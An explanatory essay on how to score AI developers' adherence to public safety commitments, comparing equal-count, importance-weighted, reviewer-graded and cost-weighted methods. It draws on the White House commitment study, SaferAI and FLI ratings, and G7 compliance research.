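# Weighting AI developers' kept and broken safety commitments by cost

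## What a cost-weighted adherence score measures and how it is computed

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety, including some to governments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Others appear in the companies' own safety frameworks, which are policies describing how a company will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The promises differ enormously in how much a company must give up to keep them. Publishing a document when a model comes out takes a few people a few weeks. A company that halts a training run because the model has become dangerous could lose billions of dollars, and perhaps its place in the market.

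An adherence score is a number summarising how well a developer has kept its safety promises. A cost-weighted score gives more weight to promises that cost more to keep. A company that gives up a month of sales to keep a promise reveals much more about how it will behave when safety and revenue conflict than one that publishes a report it would have published anyway. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Brittney Gallagher reports that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. A tally made up mostly of promises that cost little to keep could hide that pattern.

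### The breach record

A cost-weighted adherence score starts from a breach record, which lists a developer's commitments and the outcome of each. A commitment is a public promise to do or refrain from something, specific enough that an outsider could say whether the developer kept it. Many statements are too vague to count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as significant as pausing development, so a company that considers a pause and decides against it hasn't broken a commitment.

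The simplest outcomes are *kept* and *broken*. A group of companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, twelve had done so and six others, including Mistral, had not.

A commitment is *partly kept* when the developer did some of what it promised, or did it late. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Stelling and colleagues count xAI among the twelve companies that fulfilled the Seoul promise, while Gallagher lists the same episode under "Ignoring the rules". Whoever compiles the record has to decide how to classify such cases, and should state that decision.

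An outcome is *disputed* when the developer and informed outsiders disagree about it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework to mean that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The two sides disagree about whether the promise applied yet, so the competing verdicts are "broken" and "not yet tested".

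*Untested* commitments are those whose conditions have not yet arisen, such as a promise to pause training at a level of danger that no model has reached. *Withdrawn* commitments are those the developer dropped or weakened before their conditions arose. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as also having weakened or voided pause pledges.

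The distinction between tested and untested commitments is less clear than it looks, because the developer usually runs the evaluations used to decide whether a commitment's condition has arisen. In a remark Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Still, a developer that wants a clean record has a motive to find that the condition has not arisen.

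Counting a promise as kept when it never applied to the developer is called vacuous satisfaction. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that many companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no audio or image models. An outsider can learn nothing about a company's conduct from such a promise, so a careful record excludes it from the tested group.

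### Cost, importance and harm

The cost of keeping a commitment is what the developer gives up by keeping it, compared with what it would have done without the promise. Every company in the study by Wang and colleagues reported its models' capabilities, which the market rewards anyway. If a company would have published the same information without the promise, keeping the promise cost it roughly nothing, however long staff spent on the document.

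Regulators have long had to measure a similar quantity, the amount a firm gains by breaking a rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates this gain when a firm breaks a pollution rule. The EPA's *Clean Air Act Title II Vehicle & Engine Civil Penalty Policy* (2021) defines this economic benefit as the extent to which a violator is financially better off because of its noncompliance. A violator may have delayed the costs of complying, avoided them altogether, or obtained another advantage, such as profits from goods it could not lawfully have sold. Similarly, an AI developer can put off building a security programme, skip a round of outside testing entirely, or collect revenue from a model that it had promised to hold back.

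Keeping a promise can cost a developer much less than the amount it spends if the promise only brings that spending forward. The EPA's *Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984) gives a rule of thumb that a firm's benefit from delay is 5% a year of the one-time spending it put off. Suppose a developer promises a $20m security programme this year and would otherwise have built it next year. If all the spending is one-time, keeping the promise costs about $1m by this rule. It costs the full $20m only if the developer would never otherwise have built the programme.

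Most of the cost of the largest promises comes from losing ground to rivals, so it depends on what the rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, points out that some measures would be good if every leading company took them but costly and ineffective for one company alone. It suggests a conditional commitment, in which a developer promises to act if it gets assurance that the others will too. Pausing on those terms costs a developer far less than pausing alone, even though the action is the same.

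The price of breaking a promise is a separate quantity, and writers on credibility often have that one in mind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied "costly signals" in AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*, and defined them as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. It described four mechanisms:

- tying hands, where a public pledge makes retreat embarrassing;
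- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities;
- installment costs, which fall due in the future, such as sustained verification;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can offset over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

The cost of keeping a commitment excludes the embarrassment and fines that would follow from breaking it, but these do affect how to interpret a kept commitment. A developer that gives up $400m because a breach would have lost it $500m in contracts has been prudent, which is not quite the same as being willing to sacrifice revenue for safety. Fines are unlikely to explain much of a decision that large, because California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, caps them at $1m per violation.

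Cost also differs from a commitment's importance for safety and from the harm a particular breach does. The EPA framework separates all three. The agency calculates the violator's economic benefit, then adds a "gravity" component, in which "actual or possible harm" and importance to the regulatory scheme are distinct factors. It can add the components together because a penalty is meant both to take away the gain and to reflect the seriousness of the act. The designer of an adherence score has to decide which quantity the weights represent.

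Weighting by cost and weighting by importance can give very different results. Suppose a developer promises to run a filter on all its released models to block requests for help with biological weapons, and the filter costs $100,000 a year to run. The filter is important because it may be the main obstacle between a malicious amateur and expert help. One weekend the developer leaves it off, which saves almost nothing, and by luck nobody makes a dangerous request, so no harm results. This lapse would barely affect a cost-weighted score but would be one of the worst entries in an importance-weighted one.

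### The formula

The score is a weighted share:

**score = (sum of the weights of kept commitments) ÷ (sum of the weights of tested commitments)**

Let *w* be a commitment's weight, and let *k* be 1 if the developer kept the commitment and 0 if the developer broke it. The score is Σ*wk* / Σ*w*, where both sums cover only tested commitments. It lies between 0 and 100%. Only the ratios between weights matter, so measuring costs in euros instead of dollars doesn't change the score. If every weight is 1, the score is the share of tested commitments that the developer kept.

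A partly kept commitment can take a value of *k* between 0 and 1. If a commitment's verdict is disputed, scorers should compute the score under each proposed verdict and report the range. Both sums exclude untested and withdrawn commitments.

Because the score leaves items out, two developers with the same score may have faced very different numbers of tests. The AI Pluralism Index, which rates how much say affected people have over AI systems, has the same problem with missing evidence. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani computes three versions of each score: an average over the items with known answers, a lower bound that treats every unknown as 0, and an upper bound that treats every unknown as 1. He also reports coverage, the share of items with evidence. In his pilot, OpenAI scored highest, at 0.32 out of 1, with coverage of about 40%. The weighted share above corresponds to his known-only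 average, so it also needs a coverage figure.

### Two developers, three results

The figures in the following example are invented. Developers A and B have made the same five commitments, which the cost tier ranks from cheapest to most expensive. A system card is a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. An insider-threat programme guards against staff who might steal or sabotage a model.

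| Commitment | Cost tier | Cost of keeping | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card | 1 | $1m | kept | broken |
| Allow outside testing before release | 2 | $5m | kept | broken |
| Run an insider-threat programme | 3 | $20m | kept | kept |
| Delay a release by four weeks | 4 | $400m | broken | kept |
| Pause training at a danger threshold | 5 | $3bn | untested | untested |

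The pause drops out, which leaves four tested commitments. The formula then yields three different pictures, depending on the weights.

| Weight of each commitment | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Tier number | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Dollars, in millions | 26/426 = 6% | 420/426 = 99% |

A scores higher than B on a plain count but lower when the promises are weighted by tier or in dollars. Both developers kept the insider-threat promise, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A also kept the promises on the system card and outside testing, while B kept the one on the delay. B therefore scores higher whenever the delay weighs more than the system card and testing combined. The delay's weight against their combined weight is 1 against 2 on a plain count, 4 against 3 by tier, and 400 against 6 in dollars.

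The tier result is the weakest of the three because tiers rank the commitments by cost without showing how far apart the costs are. Using the tier numbers as weights assumes that the delay costs four times as much as the system card, but in the dollar column it costs 400 times as much. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would be just as justified and would keep the commitments in the same order, but they would move A to 47% and B to 80%.

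Dollar weights avoid that arbitrariness, but they make the score depend almost entirely on how the scorer judges the delay, which carries 94% of the tested weight. If A had held its model back for two of the promised four weeks and the scorer gave half credit, A's dollar score would rise from 6% to 53%, while its plain count would rise only from 75% to 88%.

The example also assumes that the delay cost both developers the same amount, which may not hold in real cases. Suppose B's model was not ready, so B would have waited four weeks even without the promise. The delay then cost B nothing. B's tested weight falls to $26m, of which it kept $20m, and its score falls from 99% to 77%.

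### Which result to believe

People who score AI developers disagree about weights because they want to learn different things. Those who favour counting all promises equally would prefer A. With their method, the scorer doesn't have to judge what a promise is worth. Wang and colleagues applied it to the White House promises.

Others set weights by importance for safety, as Stelling and colleagues do for the contents of safety frameworks. A and B then can't be ranked until someone decides how much each measure matters. A scorer who thinks outside testing is the main way to catch dangerous models might give it half the weight, and A would then score higher regardless of what the delay cost.

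Cost weights favour B. As of December 2026, no published score for AI developers appears to use them, although much of the raw material exists. AI Lab Watch keeps a page of developers' commitments, which its author says is not connected to the site's scorecard. Gallagher describes breaches case by case but gives no score. CSET sorts signals by the kind of cost they carry but does not rate companies on them.

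A fourth approach drops the weighted share and treats each outcome as evidence of how much the developer is willing to pay to keep a promise. Developer A kept promises that cost up to $20m and broke one that would have cost $400m, so its limit probably lies somewhere in between. Developer B broke promises that would have cost $1m and $5m but kept one that cost $400m, so no single limit fits its record. Anyone using this approach has to explain B's two breaches by something other than cost, perhaps carelessness or a belief that system cards are pointless.

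## Scores that count commitments equally or weight them by importance

The simplest way to score a breach record is to give every commitment the same weight, as Wang and colleagues did for the promises AI companies made to the White House. Fifteen companies signed up in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made the same eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

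Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For example, one commitment mentions empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children, so they turned it into four indicators. A company's score is the percentage of the 30 indicators it met.

The team looked only at what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had kept its promise, and a 0 if they didn't. A company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it therefore got the same score as one that broke it. Two authors separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four authors settled the rest by discussion.

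OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four indicators out of 30. The mean across all 16 companies was about 53%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%.

Some of these numbers vary between and within copies of the paper. The mean is 52% in the abstract on Wang and colleagues' journal page, 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its main text, which makes little difference. The average score for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) varies more, from 17% in the abstract to 22.9% in the main text. The higher figure doesn't fit the paper's other results. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so even if the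 other five had all scored 66.7%, the average would be only 20.8%. The company-by-company results in a longer version of the paper add up to 8 points out of a possible 48, so 17% is the better figure.

### The case for counting every promise once

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no indicators to split vague commitments into pieces that a scorer could decide. Narrow questions leave less room for opinion, and a scorer with only two marks to choose from can concentrate on the line between them. They concede that this throws away information, but point out that anyone can later combine many yes-or-no results into a more complex score.

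Equal weights apply the same thinking to the final sum. Nobody has to decide whether a research programme is worth more than a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who report flaws. Scorers can't favour a company by giving extra weight to whatever it does well. A company can still dispute the facts behind its result, but winning a dispute over one indicator changes its score by at most 3.3 percentage points. The team also published every score with its justification and sources, so readers who prefer other weights can apply them to the same data.

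This is a strong case, but the yes-or-no judgements are less mechanical than they look, which weakens it. Two scorers who each marked about half the indicators as met at random would agree on about half of them, so an agreement rate of 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to uncertainty about how the commitments apply to each company.

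The 117 disagreements average about seven per company. Settling seven indicators one way rather than the other changes a company's score by 23 points, while only 10 points separate OpenAI in first place from Microsoft in fourth. The longer version of the paper uses evidence up to the same date but ties Microsoft with OpenAI at 83.3%. The broad groups in the ranking are probably reliable, but the order of the top four is not.

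A yes-or-no mark also doesn't show how well a company kept its promise. A year after the first companies signed the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, on bug bounties. He said the text was so vague that a bounty programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

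Stein-Perlman was harsher about OpenAI, judging that it had failed to keep its promise because its bounty excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues, who looked at documents up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI both available points for bug bounties. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, but the assessors could also have disagreed about how much a company must do to keep the promise.

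Wang and colleagues deliberately set that bar low, giving credit for constructive steps even when a company also took contrary ones. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The low bar makes the judgements easier to defend but a high score less impressive.

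### Hidden weights

Counting every indicator equally doesn't count every commitment equally, because some commitments have more indicators than others.

| White House commitment | Indicators | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 7 | 23% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 13% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 13% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 10% |
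| Model-weight security | 3 | 10% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 10% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 7% |

Public reporting counts for more than twice as much as model-weight security, though nobody chose that weighting. The White House text lists more separate things for companies to report than to secure, and each one became an indicator.

These accidental weights can produce strange results. A company that did everything on the list except test its models for danger, protect them from theft and reward people for reporting flaws would meet 22 of the 30 indicators and score 73.3%, the same as Microsoft.

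The problem is worse when the heavily weighted promises are also the easy ones. All 16 companies met the indicator "report capabilities", which the market rewards anyway, so it can't distinguish between them. It adds 3.3 points to a score, the same as the indicator for an insider-threat programme, which only Anthropic gave any sign of having. The watermarking indicators, which many companies satisfied vacuously, are together worth 13.3 points.

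Averaging the eight commitments instead of the 30 indicators would give each commitment 12.5% of the score, nearly halving the weight of public reporting and nearly doubling that of third-party reporting. This method would be just as "equal" as the one Wang and colleagues used, and it would also depend on how the White House happened to group its requests under eight headings. Anyone who compiles a breach record faces the same choice. If a developer promises in one sentence to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, a scorer could reasonably count one commitment or three.

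The same list of promises also doesn't apply equally well to every company. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a commitment to secure model weights made little sense for them. Some of the eleven zeros for weight security may therefore reflect a poorly suited commitment more than carelessness. Wang and colleagues recommend making future commitments specific to a company or to its role in the supply chain. Each verdict would then be more meaningful, but companies with different lists of promises would be harder to compare.

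### Choosing weights by importance

If a scorer can't avoid giving some promises more weight than others, it seems better to choose the weights deliberately. Most people would object to the imaginary company that scores 73.3% because it neglects the measures that matter most. A scorer can correct for this with importance weights that count testing and security more than a list of intended uses.

Weighting by importance is difficult because informed people disagree about what matters most. In the earlier example, invented developer A broke only its promise to delay a release, while B broke its promises on the system card and outside testing. Suppose two reviewers each divide 100 points of importance among the four tested commitments.

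| | Reviewer who trusts outside testing | Reviewer who trusts delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card | 5 | 5 |
| Allow outside testing before release | 50 | 20 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | 25 | 25 |
| Delay a release by four weeks | 20 | 50 |
| **Developer A's score** | **80%** | **50%** |
| **Developer B's score** | **45%** | **75%** |

Both sets of weights are reasonable. One reviewer thinks outsiders catch dangers the company would miss, while the other thinks testing is useless if the company never holds a model back. They agree on every fact about A and B but rank them in opposite orders.

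One way to handle such disagreements is to fix the weights in advance and publish them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, did this when they assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each framework a percentage score on each criterion. On having an executive in charge of risk, for example, Anthropic got 75%, three other companies got 25% and the median was 0%.

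Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores for every company may mean that the scale is too strict, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI has continued to update its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

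The criteria fall into four groups, which the study calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Median score | Score for copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The four figures in the last column average 53.75%, almost exactly the overall 54%, as one would expect if the four dimensions counted equally. If so, even this weighted score gives its dimensions equal weight, and the weight of any criterion depends partly on how many others share its dimension.

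The larger limitation for measuring adherence is that Stelling and colleagues grade written policies. Their score measures how much a company has promised and how clearly, and they warn that the documents may not reflect what the company does. A company that ignored its demanding framework could still score 34%, above the 8% of a company that followed every word of a thin one.

Grading policies has an advantage over grading conduct because it can detect promises that disappear. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. A score based only on kept and broken promises would miss such changes, because a company can't break a promise it has already deleted.

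### Leaving the weights to reviewers

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead asks outside experts to grade companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

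The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so reviewers could emphasise whatever they thought most critical. It converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged them to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

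Reviewers can use their discretion to account for things a checklist would miss. For example, an expert can mark a company down because its testing was impressive on paper but irrelevant to its most dangerous model, even if no indicator covers that problem. Besides what companies publish about themselves, the evidence includes news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

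The index also has hidden weights. Adding indicators to a commitment in the White House study makes that commitment count for more, but adding indicators to a domain in the index makes each indicator count for less, because every domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. The safety-frameworks domain has four indicators and the information-sharing domain has ten. If a reviewer gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, one indicator about safety frameworks would be worth 4.2% of the total and one about information sharing only 1.7%.

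Reviewers also can't give weight to what companies don't disclose. The institute says it doesn't assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely report it. Model-weight security, where companies did worst in the White House study, therefore has no indicator of its own in the index, however important the reviewers think it is.

The index covers far more than promises. Its 37 indicators include safety benchmarks, whistleblower protections, lobbying and the military use of AI. The institute describes one of them as a measure of adherence to the pledges companies made in Seoul. A company could therefore do well because its practices are good, whether or not it promised them. That makes sense for a safety index, but it makes the overall grade a poor measure of adherence.

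### What each method gains and loses

Equal counting is the most transparent of the three methods. Anyone with a company's 30 marks can quickly work out its score and find the source behind each mark. Stelling and colleagues' method is nearly as transparent, since they give quotations and reasons for all 780 of their marks, but a reader still has to accept their view of how much each criterion matters. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. If the two reviewers in the invented example sat on such a panel, readers would see only the averages, 65% for A and 60% for B, and would probably conclude that the developers were much alike, even though each reviewer thought one was far better than the other.

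Repeatability is harder to compare, because only the White House study comes with a figure for agreement between scorers. The index's scores can be compared across editions, though. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, and all three scores fell by less than 0.1 in the following edition. The changes were larger further down the ranking, where xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47. These differences could partly reflect changes in the companies and partly changes in the index, which gained two indicators and a reviewer. Without the individual grades, an outsider can't tell how much is due to each.

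The stable scores at the top are weak evidence that a different panel would reach the same result, because most of the reviewers served on both panels and could have carried their opinions from one edition to the next. Giving identical evidence to two separate panels would be a better test. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping them consistent with each other.

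The methods also differ in what an unhappy company can dispute:

- **Equal counting:** the company can challenge individual facts, or complain that the list of indicators favours its rivals. The use of verbatim text from promises it signed makes the second complaint harder to sustain.
- **Published importance weights:** the company can challenge the weights as well as the facts. It can at least see what they are, and critics can recalculate the score with weights of their own.
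- **Reviewers' discretion:** the company can question the reviewers' judgement and motives, but it can't show that any particular weight was wrong, because nobody wrote one down.

Two of the index's indicators expose it to avoidable complaints about motives. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and the other records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company that opposes such a ban could fairly object that the index grades its opinions as well as its conduct.

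Anthropic comes first in both SaferAI's assessment and the index, but the two rankings are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-frameworks domain and draws on the evidence that SaferAI collected, though its reviewers did their own grading.

### Why expensive promises disappear

None of the 30 White House indicators requires a company to delay a release, withhold a model or stop training. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a company would give up substantial revenue for safety. This is more a limit of the promises than of the arithmetic, but counting promises equally would be a problem even with a better list. A developer that keeps nine cheap promises and breaks its only expensive one scores 90%. If it makes and keeps ten more cheap promises, it scores 95%, though it is no more willing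 to make a sacrifice than before.

Importance weights make such padding less effective, because trivial promises add little to the score. But some important promises are cheap, so a developer can still score well while breaking the expensive ones. Suppose that a scorer gives 50 points to the $100,000 filter against biological weapons requests, 30 to outside testing that costs $5m and 20 to a release delay that costs $400m. A developer that keeps the first two promises and breaks the third scores 80%, even though it accepted only $5.1m of the $405.1m total cost. The score fairly reflects how many important things the developer did, but it is a misleading guide to what the developer will do the next time safety is expensive.

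Scorers who grade written policies give a company credit before it has sacrificed anything. A company that clearly promises to pause training at a certain level of danger can earn marks on the day it publishes its framework. Writing the promise requires almost nothing of the company, and the promise is untested at that point.

Expert reviewers could take costly choices into account, but readers can't tell whether they did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. It also quotes reviewers criticising the company's "questionable military engagements". Both bear on military use, one of nine indicators in the domain on current harms. Anthropic got a B- for the whole domain, which doesn't show how much credit, if any, the reviewers gave it for giving up the contract.

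The scores also barely changed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its overall score was 2.67 in the edition of the index before the change and 2.66 in the one after. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led its coverage of the new edition with the finding that leading companies had weakened their commitments. That finding came from the written part of the institute's report, and readers could hardly have inferred it from the scores alone.

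## Scores that weight commitments by cost or ambition

A developer may keep every promise because it takes its word seriously, or because it never promised anything difficult. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that a high rate of compliance with treaties may only show that governments agreed to do easy things. Weighting promises by cost is one way to tell the two explanations apart.

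Researchers at the University of Toronto scored how well members of the G7 kept their promises. The G7, called the G8 while Russia took part, is a group of seven large democracies whose leaders meet every year and publish what they have agreed. On a scale from −100% to 100%, members scored 81% for the 2000 summit in Okinawa, against an average of 37% for the previous four summits. In *The G8 and Conflict Prevention*, Kirton, Kokotsis and colleagues considered whether the scorers had simply picked easy promises, a problem they call "easy commitment selection bias".

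They illustrate the remedy with two promises. Governments score 100% on a trade promise rated 3 out of 6 for difficulty, and 80% on an environmental promise rated 6 out of 6. Trade ranks first on the unweighted scores, but multiplying each score by the promise's difficulty as a fraction of 6 gives 50% for trade and 80% for the environment.

Online shopping suggests another argument for weights. A seller could collect 200 good ratings by delivering $5 phone cases, then take $2,000 for a laptop and never send it. The seller's unweighted score would be 99.5%. Weighting by price would lower it to 33%, because the seller delivered $1,000 of the $3,000 of goods that customers paid for. Someone about to buy a laptop would find the weighted score more useful. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a developer would hold back a profitable model learns little from its record on system cards.

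Weighting by cost also makes it harder for a developer to raise its score by adding cheap promises. The developer in the earlier example scored 90% on a plain count by keeping nine cheap promises and breaking its only expensive one. If the cheap promises cost $1m each and the expensive one $400m, it scores 2% by cost, and keeping ten more $1m promises would raise that only to 4.5%.

Weighting commitments by cost requires someone to measure that cost. Researchers who study the G7 have tried to measure something close to it for more than thirty years, and their work is the nearest thing to a working precedent for scoring AI developers.

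### Comparing promises with results

The first systematic scores came from two economists. Von Furstenberg and Daniels, in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992), scored 209 economic promises from the first 15 summits, held between 1975 and 1989. They used only promises specific enough to measure, and gave each one a score:

**score = change achieved ÷ change promised**

Suppose a government promises to raise its growth rate from 3% to 5%, a change of two percentage points. If growth reaches 4%, the government has achieved half the promised change and scores 0.5. If growth falls to 2%, the government has moved one point in the wrong direction and scores −0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1, so a government that overshoots its promise still scores 1.

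The average over all 209 promises was 0.317, so governments delivered roughly a third of the change they had promised. They did better on energy (0.67) than on inflation (0.22), which accounted for 84 of the promises. The rule makes no allowance for bad luck or changed circumstances, so the score for each possible result is known in advance. An AI developer scored this way would have little reason to dispute its score, because it could have worked it out when it made the promise.

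The method's weakness is that it divides by the size of a promise, so the score doesn't reflect how large the promise was. A government that promises four points of growth and delivers only two gets a score of 0.5, while one that promises half a point and delivers it gets a 1. Governments could therefore raise their averages by promising less. Von Furstenberg and Daniels did not think that leaders mainly made safe promises, but the scores alone couldn't show whether they were right.

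Their later work compared the promises with economic forecasts that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published at about the time of each summit, as Kokotsis and Daniels (1999) explain in *G8 Summits and Compliance*. If the OECD already expected growth of 5%, a government that promised 5% had promised nothing extra. The comparison indicated that the promises were ambitious and that governments partly kept them. One official preparing the 1997 summit had claimed the opposite, that summits tend to "under-promise and over-deliver".

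This part of the G7 work comes closest to measuring the cost of keeping a commitment, because it compares the promise with what would probably have happened anyway. A scorer could do something similar for an AI developer. If a developer promises four weeks of outside testing before a release, and well-informed forecasters had expected it to allow three weeks anyway, the promise adds one week. The scorer would still have to estimate what that week costs the developer. The larger obstacle is that nobody routinely publishes forecasts of how long AI companies will test their models, whereas the OECD routinely forecasts growth and inflation.

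### Rating promises for ambition

Most G7 promises don't concern quantities that anyone forecasts. Later researchers therefore rated the text of each promise. In this research, ambition means how much more than before a commitment asks of those who make it. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, a student paper at Toronto, gave one point for each of five features. A promise earned a point if it:

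- changed the status quo instead of maintaining it;
- named specific measures;
- set a target date;
- created a new institution instead of using an existing one;
- dealt with an issue that the past five summits had not addressed.

Juricevic rated 57 promises on trade and debt. None scored more than 3, and none earned the point for a new institution. In practice the scale had four levels of ambition, with a few half points in between.

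Juricevic weighted promises by a broader rating of "significance", reasoning that a promise can be ambitious without mattering much. The rating combined ambition, novelty, the urgency of the problem, and whether the promise reached beyond the G8 countries. The results for four trade promises show how much the weights can change. A score of +1 means the country kept the promise, 0 means work was in progress, and −1 means the country failed to keep it.

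| Summit | Weight | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon 1996 | 0.70 | 0 | +1 |
| Denver 1997 | 0.40 | +1 | −1 |
| Birmingham 1998 | 0.70 | 0 | +1 |
| Cologne 1999 | 0.80 | +1 | +1 |
| **Unweighted total** | | **+2** | **+2** |
| **Weighted share** | | **46%** | **69%** |

The two countries tie on the unweighted total, but Canada has a much higher weighted share because its one failure was on the promise with the lowest weight. Juricevic calculated the last row by adding up the weighted results and dividing by the total weight of 2.60, which is the same formula as a cost-weighted adherence score.

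The weights mix cost with importance, however, so a promise that costs little can get a high weight. Suppose an AI developer promises for the first time to publish a two-page summary of its safety tests by June 1. The promise changes the status quo, names a measure, sets a date and raises a new issue, so it scores 4 out of 5 for ambition, even though keeping it would cost almost nothing. A promise to keep withholding a dangerous model for as long as the danger lasts would score much lower but could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

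Kirton and colleagues used a similar six-point scale for Okinawa, and found that weighting reduced the score from 81% to 59%. The drop comes from how they calculated the average. They multiplied each result by a weight between 0.5 and 1, then divided by the number of promises instead of the total weight. Germany and the United Kingdom therefore scored only 72%, even though they kept every promise assessed. Dividing by the total weight gives an overall score of 82%, slightly above the unweighted 81%, so members had kept their ambitious promises about as well as the rest.

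Another scale ranks a government's promises by whether they cover instruments, outcomes or both. An instrument is something the government controls directly, such as its aid budget, and an outcome is a result it can only influence, such as lower inflation. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020) rates promises of instruments as the least ambitious and promises of both as the most ambitious, with promises of outcomes in between. For an AI developer, spending $20m on security would be an instrument, and preventing the theft of its model weights would be an outcome.

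Burton (2016), in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, applied a four-point version of this scale to 108 promises from six summits. She reported that members tended to comply less where ambition was higher (a correlation of −0.78). The 2015 summit had the lowest ambition and the highest compliance, and the 2010 summit had the reverse.

This result would support treating ambition as a measure of cost, but it may be weaker than it looks, because Burton averaged ambition and compliance for each summit before comparing them. If the correlation comes from six averages, it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It also wouldn't show that members broke a summit's ambitious promises more often than its easy ones.

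### How 75% became 61%

The most recent and simplest attempt, *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton, 2026), divides promises into two groups by their verbs. A promise has high ambition if G7 members say they will do more than before, with verbs such as "adopt", "build", "enhance" or "dismantle", and low ambition if they commit to nothing more than before, with verbs such as "reaffirm", "continue" or "support".

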